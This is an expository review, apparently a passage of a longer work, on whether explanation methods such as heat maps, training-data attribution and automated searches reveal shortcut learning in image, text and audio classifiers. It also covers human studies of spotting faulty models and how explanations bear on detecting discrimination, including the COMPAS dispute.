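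The score also counts how often a small step raises the output, not by how much, and the step is made inside the network rather than in a real picture. If most of the example pictures of women were taken indoors, the direction may partly represent "indoors". Editing the pictures or comparing matched ones would help rule this out.

### Tracing a prediction to the training images

Some shortcuts do not appear in the test image. Suppose every sheep picture in the training data has a red square in the corner. The model may then classify a sheep without the square as a cow, and no heat map of that picture can highlight the missing square.

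Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, ran this experiment. They added the square to training pictures of sheep, left pictures of cows and all test pictures unaltered, and fine-tuned a standard image network. The network often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM, a common heat map method, highlighted the sheep itself in a misclassified picture, which gave no hint of the cause.

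They therefore looked for the training pictures behind the error. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of error, and the gradient of the loss shows which adjustments matter for a given picture. Bacha and George compare the gradients for a training picture and a test picture:

S(train, test) = cos(∇θ loss(test), ∇θ loss(train))

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and θ stands for the model's parameters. A positive score means a small training step on the first picture would also reduce the error on the second, while a negative score means the step would increase that error.

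This approximates what would happen if the picture had been left out of training. The influence function, a more established approximation, also accounts for how the total loss curves around the trained parameters. Bacha and George tried it and often got outliers that explained little about the particular test picture.

To find which part of an influential training picture mattered, Bacha and George calculate how the score would change if each of its pixels changed slightly. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the pixel map highlighted the square.

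The researchers also tested whether such maps pick out the right pixels. They took 50 test pictures and the 20 most helpful training pictures for each, giving 1,000 pairs. They kept only the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest, blanked the rest, and trained the network for one more step on the result. This reduced the loss on the test picture by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.083. The advantage was statistically clear when they kept between 10% and 60% of the pixels, but not at 70%.

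The researchers also varied how many training pictures of dogs carried a coloured patch. As the share rose, the network increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the maps' weight fell on the patch. The evidence so far concerns large, bright patches planted by the researchers. Natural shortcuts can be much less distinct, and an analyst who does not know what to expect may not recognise them in a noisy map.

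### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In a well-known case from medical imaging, outside data supported what explanations had suggested. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined how such networks worked.

The training data made shortcuts likely because X-rays of patients with COVID-19 usually came from one collection and X-rays of patients without it came from another. Any difference between the collections, such as in the equipment or the lettering on the images, could therefore predict the diagnosis in both training and test images.

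DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data combined in this way and computed heat maps. Besides the lungs, the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, including the letters near the edge that mark the patient's left or right side. If the networks relied on such cues, they should do worse where the cues no longer matched the diagnosis, and their performance did drop sharply on X-rays from other hospitals.

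This drop shows that the networks had learned something specific to the original collections, but not that the letters were responsible, since patients and scanners also differ between hospitals. The heat maps narrow down the candidates, and editing only the letters tests one of them directly. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data can miss a shortcut. If the new hospital's images contain the same cue, the network will perform well there too.

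### An automated search in text

In the cases so far, a person had to notice the suspicious feature and think of a way to test it. Researchers have started to automate both steps. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that uses large language models to propose shortcuts a text classifier might have learned, then tests whether the classifier relies on them.

Their main experiment uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One known shortcut is to answer "implies" when the sentences share many words. The shortcut fails on pairs like "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse".

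UNMASK first shows GPT-4o small batches of examples without their labels and asks for superficial patterns. Each proposal must include a line of code that checks whether an example has the pattern, for instance whether its second sentence contains "never", so the pattern can be tested on the whole dataset. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 examples, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

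The system then looks for patterns associated with a label. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present as when it is absent (the odds ratio). The association must also pass a significance test that corrects for the number of patterns tried, and pass again on examples that were set aside. Ten patterns remained after the final selection.

At this point UNMASK has found patterns in the dataset that correlate with labels, but the classifier may not use them. To test a pattern, UNMASK uses GPT-4o to rewrite examples, removing the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut if these edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

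The system confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two older language models whose shortcuts on this task other researchers had already studied. Rewriting sentence pairs that shared more than two words lowered BERT's probability for "implies" by 15 points on average. Three patterns that BERT used, all linked to contradiction, had little effect on RoBERTa. Studying the dataset alone could not have revealed this difference, because both models were trained on the same data.

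The pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, pairs a word such as "always" in the first sentence with a word such as "never" in the second. It failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation need not become a shortcut. That is true in general, but this example is weak support because the test used only 27 edited examples. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, close to the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed with 421 examples. The researchers estimate that a test that small had only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect.

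In film reviews, words such as "terrible" predict a negative review because they express the opinion the classifier is meant to detect, so they are not shortcuts. UNMASK tested five such patterns on one dataset and eight on another and flagged none. This makes sense, since a rewrite that keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words.

The edits are fairly reliable. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that the system had accepted and found that 94 kept the correct label. But an edit often removes several overlapping patterns at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

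The intervention also does not show whether relying on a feature is wrong. In a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or acceptable, UNMASK confirmed ten patterns. Some were troubling, such as mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation. Together they covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, although the system did not use those annotations. A search based on single words had listed only insults. But UNMASK's largest effect also came from insults, such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are surely part of what makes a comment toxic. Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points.

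A full UNMASK search on MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees. The main limitation is that UNMASK must express each shortcut as a short true-or-false test in code. It can therefore find shortcuts based on a word list or a length threshold, but not ones based on topic or writing style.

### Automated searches in audio and images

Shortcuts are harder to find in audio because an explanation of a clip only picks out moments in it. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes those moments in words. Its system silences random stretches of a clip and records how the classifier's output changes, much as LIME does with patches of an image. It keeps the most important 10% of the clip and uses six audio-language models to describe the sound. Another language model summarises the descriptions from 30 clips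 of each class, and the system keeps a concept if at least three of the six models produced it.

The researchers trained classifiers on five datasets in which one class always occurred with an unrelated sound, such as applause with laughter. To see whether a classifier had learned the shortcut, they tested it on clips with and without that sound. The table gives its recall, averaged over the target class and all the other classes.

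| Target class and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Did the system name the sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Yes |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Yes |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Yes, as "speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | No, only "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | No |

Recall fell significantly for every pair except dog and clock, so Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned four shortcuts. The system clearly identified three of them, and its output correctly did not include clock. When the researchers trained comparison classifiers on clips without the accompanying sounds, none of the three identified sounds appeared among their concepts.

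In the bird result, part of the drop from 0.889 to 0.713 may have nothing to do with wind. The clips with and without wind are different recordings, and the windy ones may simply be easier. A classifier trained without wind scored 0.845 on the windy clips and 0.762 on the others. Adding wind to the same bird recordings would give a cleaner test.

The descriptions also contain mistakes. The audio-language models described some applause as an explosion, and music that the system had cut off abruptly as a beep. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that unexpected concepts like these can point to further shortcuts in the data. They could be right about crowd noise, which the dataset's labels record in 21 of the 30 applause clips. However, they did not test whether removing it changes the classifier's output.

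In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) start from a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and look for the parts of an image through which it affects the prediction. They compare heat maps from three models: the model under examination, a reference model trained on the same task with data in which the attribute is roughly balanced, and a model trained to predict the attribute itself.

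The method divides each picture into a grid and ranks the squares by how much each model relies on them. It then takes the rankings of the examined model and the model that predicts sex, removes whatever the reference model's ranking can explain, and correlates what remains. A high correlation suggests that the examined model relies on the same squares as the model that predicts sex, beyond what the task requires. The squares' contributions to the correlation form a map of the possible shortcut. Like SpRAy, the method then groups similar maps, because different pictures may involve different shortcuts.

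Agreement between two models is only indirect evidence, though. A square can add to the correlation because both models rely on it more than expected, or because both rely on it less. Achara and colleagues therefore tested the maps by altering what the models could use. Across five datasets, including faces, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, hiding the areas that the maps linked to the intended task made predictions substantially worse. Weakening the suspected shortcut areas inside the network while strengthening the task areas generally narrowed the performance gaps between groups. These results suggest that the maps carry information about what the models use. However, the attribute must be known in advance, so the method can only locate shortcuts that researchers already suspect.

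## Do people find a fault they did not already suspect?

In many published cases where transparency methods revealed a fault, the researchers had planted it or already suspected it. Ribeiro and colleagues chose their photographs so that every wolf was on snow, and Bacha and George added the red squares that their maps later highlighted. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical image models, notes that work on detecting bias often covers only one type of bias and relies on prior knowledge of it or labels for it.

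Other discoveries were surprises. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They had given it many variables from the MIMIC records without selecting them first. A closer look showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death, so the model could misjudge patients' risk of death if visiting habits changed.

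Cases like this show that people sometimes notice an unexpected fault, but not how often. If 20 teams inspect explanations of faulty models and only one notices the fault, that team has something to publish, while the other 19 don't know they missed anything. Measuring the success rate requires an experiment in which the researchers know the fault and the people reading the explanations do not.

### Hiding the fault from the reader

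In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find a fault they did not already suspect. In their scenario, an engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag, but nobody has told her this, so she has to discover it from the explanations.

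To create such networks, they trained classifiers for three tasks: judging a child's developmental stage from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and recognising dog breeds. They altered the training pictures of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, by adding a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. They call the tag and stripes visible signals and the less pronounced blur a non-visible one.

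They then checked that each network had learned the shortcut. They took pictures that did not contain the signal and that the network had placed in some other class, added the signal, and measured the "spurious score":

spurious score = share of these pictures that switch to the altered class

For example, if adding the tag to 200 such X-rays makes the network label 180 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. These cut-offs exclude models that rely moderately on a signal, so the results concern strong shortcuts.

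The researchers used three measures to compare explanations of the faulty and sound models. *Known-signal detection* measures how closely a faulty model's explanation of a picture containing the signal matches an ideal explanation, which would highlight only the signal. A high score means that the explanation can reveal the fault, but only if someone looks at a picture containing the signal.

*Cause for concern* measures how closely a faulty model's explanations of ordinary pictures match a sound model's. Despite the name, a high score means the faulty model's explanations look normal, so the engineer has no reason to worry and may miss the fault.

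*False alarm* compares the two models' explanations on pictures that contain the signal. If the score is high, the sound model seems to rely on the signal as the faulty one does. A variant compares the sound model's explanation with the ideal explanation for a faulty model, which highlights only the signal.

### Heat maps and false alarms

All of these scores for heat maps use the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave similar results, but guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals backwards through the network, gave different ones. The table shows average scores for the hand X-rays.

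| Measure | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

If an engineer inspects a tagged X-ray, the heat map will probably highlight the tag. It will barely highlight a blurred background, even though the model relies on the background just as heavily.

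The heat maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. On dog pictures, they were almost useless for telling faulty models from sound ones. With plain gradients, the maps' similarity score against an ideal map highlighting only the tag was 0.76 for sound models and 0.71 for faulty ones.

False alarms like these can outnumber the real findings. Suppose an engineer checks 100 models, 10 of which rely on a tag. The heat maps highlight the tag for 9 of those 10, but also for 45 of the other 90. She will suspect 54 models, of which only 9 rely on the tag.

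Guided backpropagation detected the known tag best, but its maps looked much the same across models. Adebayo and colleagues cite research showing that such methods do not respond to the parameters in a network's higher layers. If so, guided backpropagation may highlight a conspicuous tag regardless of what the model has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heat maps do not reveal a tag nobody suspects. The score of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this. The scores of 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods are harder to interpret. By the researchers' own guideline they mean weak similarity, so the faulty models' maps of ordinary X-rays did differ from the sound models'. But two sound models trained from different random starting points might also produce different maps, and an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare it with.

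### Concept tests and influential training pictures

Concept tests had fewer false alarms. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. The researchers treated these regions, along with the tag, stripes and blur, as concepts and measured how much the models' outputs depended on each. The scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur.

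When the researchers tested only the medical concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound models. An engineer who didn't think to test for a tag would therefore see nothing unusual. The researchers also tried ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and proposes those segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

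When the test picture contained the signal, ranking the training pictures by their influence on the prediction worked for all three signals, including the blur. The faulty model's list then included more pictures with the same signal. But the engineer has to pick a test picture that contains the signal and notice what the listed pictures have in common.

Adebayo and colleagues warn that a standard quality check could even give "illusory confidence" in a faulty model. The check counts how many of the most influential training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, and a higher count is supposed to be better. But the count rose for faulty models, presumably because every training picture with the tag was in the same class.

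### Two hundred people judge the models

Similarity scores don't measure what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Participants saw either a model's predictions alone or the predictions with one kind of explanation, then rated whether they would recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

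| What participants saw | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led uninformed participants to reject the faulty models conclusively. Among informed participants, only those who saw concept tests did so. This fits how concept tests work, since someone who knows about the tag can check its score directly.

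The results are still a little better than the paper's title suggests. Each kind of explanation lowered uninformed participants' median rating of faulty models from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. With heat maps and concept tests, the median for sound models stayed at 4, so these explanations made people more hesitant about the faulty models specifically. Lists of influential pictures also lowered the ratings of sound models, so they did not help people tell the two apart.

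Only 51 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. We therefore cannot infer from the medians how well a team of specialists would do, especially if it had days to investigate instead of one survey.

### Clues that a computer can read

A few months later, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more useful information than these results suggest. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that had to decide from an explanation whether the model relied on a shortcut.

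The experiment used two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise across the picture as the planted signal. It included 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones for each signal. The classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds using explanations of 70 models of each, then judged explanations of the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy on those explanations is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give about 0.5.

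The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as it can be, its average loss, measured in bits, is

loss ≈ 1 − DJS

Here DJS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the faulty models' explanations differ, as a group, from the sound models'. It ranges from 0, when the two groups look the same and the classifier can only guess, to 1, when they never overlap and the classifier can be right every time. The classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead. The table gives the range of scores across the three signals.

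| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (solid shapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The most surprising scores came from pictures that did not contain the signal and belonged to a class unconnected with it. On the solid shapes, the classifier still identified the faulty models from heat maps of these pictures at least 98% of the time, though Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in the maps that a person could have used. On the flat shapes, its accuracy on such pictures was between 59% and 69%.

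This is good evidence that the explanations contain traces of the fault, but weaker evidence that anyone could use them to find an unknown one. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each signal on examples from 140 models they had already labelled as faulty or sound. An engineer with one suspect model has no such collection, and to build one she would have to know which fault to plant. The classifiers may also have responded partly to other effects of training on altered pictures.

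Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. In one test, they replaced the heat maps with random noise, which contains no information about the model. The noise still scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, almost as high as the 1.000 for an invented, ideal method. Cardozo and colleagues' own score separated the two clearly, with 0.512 for the noise and 0.823 for the ideal method.

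The similarity calculation may explain part of this problem. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two images of random noise have a similarity close to zero, but in the test by Cardozo and colleagues the similarity between noisy maps was nearly 1. The main criticism still holds, because similarity scores for heat maps, concepts and training pictures use different scales and cannot be compared.

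The two papers disagree less than their titles imply, because explanations can differ in ways that people do not notice. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a trained computer can detect any difference between explanations of faulty and sound models, while Adebayo and colleagues also tested what people do with the explanations.

### A clear model can make large errors harder to spot

People can also miss a fault in a transparent model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. They all saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's formula.

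The simplest version of the model used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This works for ordinary flats but overprices a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the two extra bathrooms add $700,000. The researchers invented that flat to see whether people would correct the price.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they corrected the inflated price less than those who didn't see it. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result. The gap in correction was fairly small, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, based on the reported test statistics.

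The gap disappeared in the third experiment, in which about 1,000 participants priced every flat themselves before they learned that there was a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that this made participants look more carefully at each flat, and that the numbers in the formula had distracted people in the earlier experiments.

They tested this idea in the fourth experiment, with 800 participants. Half saw a message pointing out that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula but not the message corrected the error less than people who saw neither, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. People who saw the message corrected the price more, whether or not they saw the formula, and there was no significant difference between those two groups.

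These results support the explanation that too much information hides the unusual case. But the message also showed people where the problem was, which they had failed to notice on their own. The researchers suggest that a second model could flag unusual cases automatically. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the formula until someone requests it.

The participants were members of the public, and the experiments covered one task and one type of model. The experiments also tested whether people notice an error in a single prediction, which is different from finding a pattern that affects a whole dataset.

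### Data scientists overtrust their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied whether professionals who build models do better, using two popular tools, SHAP for feature attributions and InterpretML for generalized additive models. Two of the researchers, Nori and Caruana, had helped develop InterpretML, so the team had no obvious reason to make the tools look bad.

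Researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 people to check whether their observations held on a larger scale. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) summarises the study as finding that data scientists often misused the tools and trusted their output too much.

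Someone who treats a tidy chart as proof that the model is sound may stop looking for odd curves. But the study did not randomly assign data scientists to work with or without the tools, so it cannot show whether people would have found more faults without them.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The most direct test in medicine is a randomized trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the trial, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

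Each clinician was asked to judge two cases without help and then six with predictions from an AI model. The researchers had deliberately biased the predictions in three of those six cases. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps alongside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. This should have warned a clinician who understood the heat maps.

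Without help, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed with each kind of help.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

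The biased predictions clearly lowered accuracy. Heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 percentage points, but this could easily be chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit therefore remains possible, perhaps even one that recovers more than half of the lost accuracy, but in this trial the heat maps did not reliably protect patients from a strong bias.

Clinicians in the trial saw only three biased cases, so they had little opportunity to spot a pattern. Someone who reviewed 50 patients over the age of 80 might notice that the model diagnosed pneumonia in nearly all of them. But a clinician on a ward also sees one patient at a time, so the trial is realistic in that respect.

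Other medical studies do little to settle the question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Predictions from an AI model raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy, but a survey can't show whether they would have noticed a faulty model.

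Some evidence also suggests that explanations can help people reject a wrong prediction. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI model had been wrong, their judgement shifted towards the right answer after they saw the explanation for the model's mistake. The researchers attribute this to people reflecting on their own decisions. This is a benefit, but people can correct an answer without working out what is wrong with the model.

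### When people are more likely to notice

Transparency has the clearest advantage when people can see and name the fault. A tag stands out in a heat map, and a column called "priest's visit" is easy to understand. But a blur has no obvious location, and a doctor cannot tell from highlighted bones that the model is using age.

The reader also has to look at a relevant case. If 1% of a hospital's X-rays carry a tag, an engineer who inspects 50 random heat maps has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one tagged X-ray, and would need to inspect about 300 for a 95% chance. Adebayo and colleagues add that the heat map must explain the score for the class linked to the tag. A map for "late puberty" may show nothing unusual if the tag is linked to "pre-puberty". Methods that sort the heat maps of a whole dataset reduce this problem, though a rare fault may still form too small a group to notice.

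Engineers who already suspect a fault can choose the right case much more easily, but they also need the explanation less. If they suspect the tag, they can run a behavioural audit instead, pasting the tag onto other X-rays as Adebayo and colleagues did for the spurious score. A sound model's predictions hardly change under this test, so it also avoids the false alarms. Explanations are more useful when the suspected feature is hard to edit realistically, as bone density is, or when there are too many possible features to test individually.

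Knowing the subject can also help, as the asthma rule in the pneumonia data showed. But the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues also had medical knowledge. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts made about as many errors as non-experts after receiving incorrect advice, even when the experts thought the advice was of lower quality.

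The form of the explanation may account for part of the difference. The asthma rule named the feature that lowered the risk, so a doctor could compare it with what she knew. To recognise the pneumonia model's bias, a clinician had to know that bone density is related to age, that a network can use age as a shortcut, and that the coloured areas marked what the model had used. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Training clinicians to read heat maps might therefore help, but the trial did not test this.

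Whether people notice a fault probably also depends on their task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented their misleading flats by searching the model's formula for a way to make the model fail. They could see at once that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they say this weakness would have been harder to find with an opaque model. Many of their participants, who were trying to price a flat, missed the problem even though they had the same formula in front of them.

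## Can transparency show that a model discriminates?

People use "discrimination" to mean at least three things, and a model can show one without the others. It can use a protected attribute directly, for example by deducting points for being a woman, which is easier to notice when the data has a column called "race" or "sex". The model can also use a proxy, such as a postcode that indicates a person's likely race. Or its outcomes can differ between groups, whatever features it uses.

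Explanations are best at detecting direct use of a protected attribute such as sex. Anyone can look up the weight that a transparent model gives to sex. For an opaque model, feature attribution can estimate how much sex affects the output, and an auditor can check the estimate by changing only the entry for sex. A model without a column for sex cannot use it directly, although a language model that screens CVs may get the same information from applicants' first names.

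An explanation may show that a model relies on postcodes, but people also need data on who lives in them to detect whether postcodes act as a proxy for group membership. They can measure a gap in outcomes between groups without an explanation, using only a list of the decisions and each person's group.

### A proxy that attribution can miss

Suppose a lender approves everyone except applicants from one postcode, where 80% of group A and 20% of group B live. Only 20% of group A get a loan, compared with 80% of group B. The rule doesn't use group membership, so changing an applicant's recorded group doesn't change the decision. An attribution method that varies each input independently will therefore give group membership a score of zero and attribute the decision entirely to the postcode. This describes the rule correctly, but someone who looks only at the score for group membership will miss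 the gap of 60 percentage points in approval rates.

SHAP can give a different answer, depending on how it treats the features it has not yet revealed. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines SHAP using the model's average output for people who share the revealed features. If the two groups are the same size, the lender approves half of all applicants. For someone from group A who lives in the excluded postcode, revealing the group first lowers the expected approval rate from 50% to 20%, and revealing the postcode then lowers it to zero. If the postcode is revealed first, the rate falls from 50% to zero, and revealing the group then changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −15 percentage points for group membership and −35 for the postcode.

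This version of SHAP picks up the proxy, but it also gives a score to an attribute that the rule does not use. So a lender can discriminate even when group membership scores zero, and a score of −15 does not prove that the lender used group membership.

"Fairness through unawareness" means leaving protected attributes out of a model and hoping for equal treatment. Pi notes that explanation tools often repeat this approach, because they check whether a model recognises features tied to protected attributes rather than whether the data are biased with respect to those attributes.

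### Splitting a gap by feature

Explanations are more helpful once someone has measured a gap and wants to know where it comes from. If a model's score is a weighted sum of features, the difference between two groups' average scores is

gap = Σj wj · (mean of xj in group A − mean of xj in group B)

Here wj is the weight on feature xj. Suppose a credit score gives a weight of 0.5 to time in the current job and −1 to missed payments, with both features on a standard scale. Group A's average is 0.4 lower for time in the current job and 0.6 higher for missed payments. Job time contributes 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2 to the gap, and missed payments contribute −1 × 0.6 = −0.6. The total gap is −0.8, and missed payments account for 75% of it.

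The same arithmetic works for a generalized additive model if the analyst replaces each weighted feature with the points from its curve. It also works for SHAP, because SHAP scores add up too. Pi describes using SHAP this way to split the demographic parity difference, the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions.

A feature can account for more than 100% of the gap when another feature partly offsets it. If a third feature added 0.4 points in group A's favour, the total gap would shrink to −0.4 and missed payments would account for 150% of it. When columns contain overlapping information, such as weight in kilograms and in pounds, equally accurate models can also split the same gap differently. A gap in average scores does not directly determine the gap in approvals, which also depends on how many people in each group score near the cut-off.

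Even a perfect split does not show whether the gap is justified. Group A may really miss more payments, and missed payments may predict default equally well in both groups. Or the lenders who serve group A may report every late payment while those who serve group B overlook the first two. The calculation gives −0.6 in both cases, so someone has to investigate how the records were made to tell them apart. Even if the records are accurate, people may disagree about whether a lender should penalise missed payments that resulted from past discrimination in hiring. Causal definitions of fairness try to make such distinctions precise, but they need assumptions about the world that cannot be derived from the model.

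### What researchers claim for explanations

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles that link explanations to fairness and sorted their claims into seven types. Some authors say only that explanations help achieve fairness in general. Others say that explanations help people report unfairness, analyse its sources or reduce it. The remaining claims are that explanations inform people's judgements of fairness, make systems seem fairer to them, or let them build their own ideas of fairness into a model.

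Deck and colleagues find many of these claims vague, weakly grounded in ethics, or poorly matched to what the methods can do. For example, they quote a paper that calls an algorithm fair if it does not explicitly use protected features, a test the postcode lender would pass.

Their most useful technical point is that low importance for a protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal outcomes between groups. The postcode rule shows why it is not sufficient. It is also not necessary. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores at least 60 on a test. Two groups are equally able, but one scores 10 points lower because its members cannot afford to retake the test. A model that adds 10 points for that group admits both at the same rate. An attribution chart will show that the model relies heavily on group membership, but removing that reliance will create a gap in admission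 rates.

Deck and colleagues therefore warn against treating any use of a protected attribute as unfair. They note that hate speech uses different language for different targets, so a detector that considers the target group can be both fairer and more accurate. Forcing it to ignore the group could make it rely on whichever patterns predict best for the majority.

These arguments count against using explanations as proof of fairness, but they do not show that explanations are useless. Deck and colleagues describe explanations as one tool among many, while Baker and Xiang make explainability the foundation of responsible AI. The latter view seems too strong for fairness, since people can measure some kinds of unfairness without explaining the model.

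### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and its owner, then called Northpointe, rejected the allegation (Humerick, 2020, *Reprogramming Fairness*). COMPAS is opaque mainly because the company keeps the formula secret.

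ProPublica relied partly on COMPAS's error rates in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants as high risk. Northpointe used a different standard of fairness, which was that defendants with the same score should be equally likely to be rearrested, whatever their race.

Academic researchers cited in Issues in Science and Technology's *What is "Fair"?* argue that no score could have met both standards, because the groups had different rates of rearrest. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and in each group 60% of those labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk are rearrested. If 400 people are rearrested in group A and 300 in group B, then 500 people in group A and 250 in group B must have been labelled high risk. Each label corresponds to the same chance of rearrest in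 both groups, but 33% of the people in group A who are not rearrested were labelled high risk (200 of 600), compared with 14% in group B (100 of 700).

Explaining the model cannot remove this conflict or settle which standard matters more. Finding the conflict didn't require an explanation either, since the scores and arrest records were enough.

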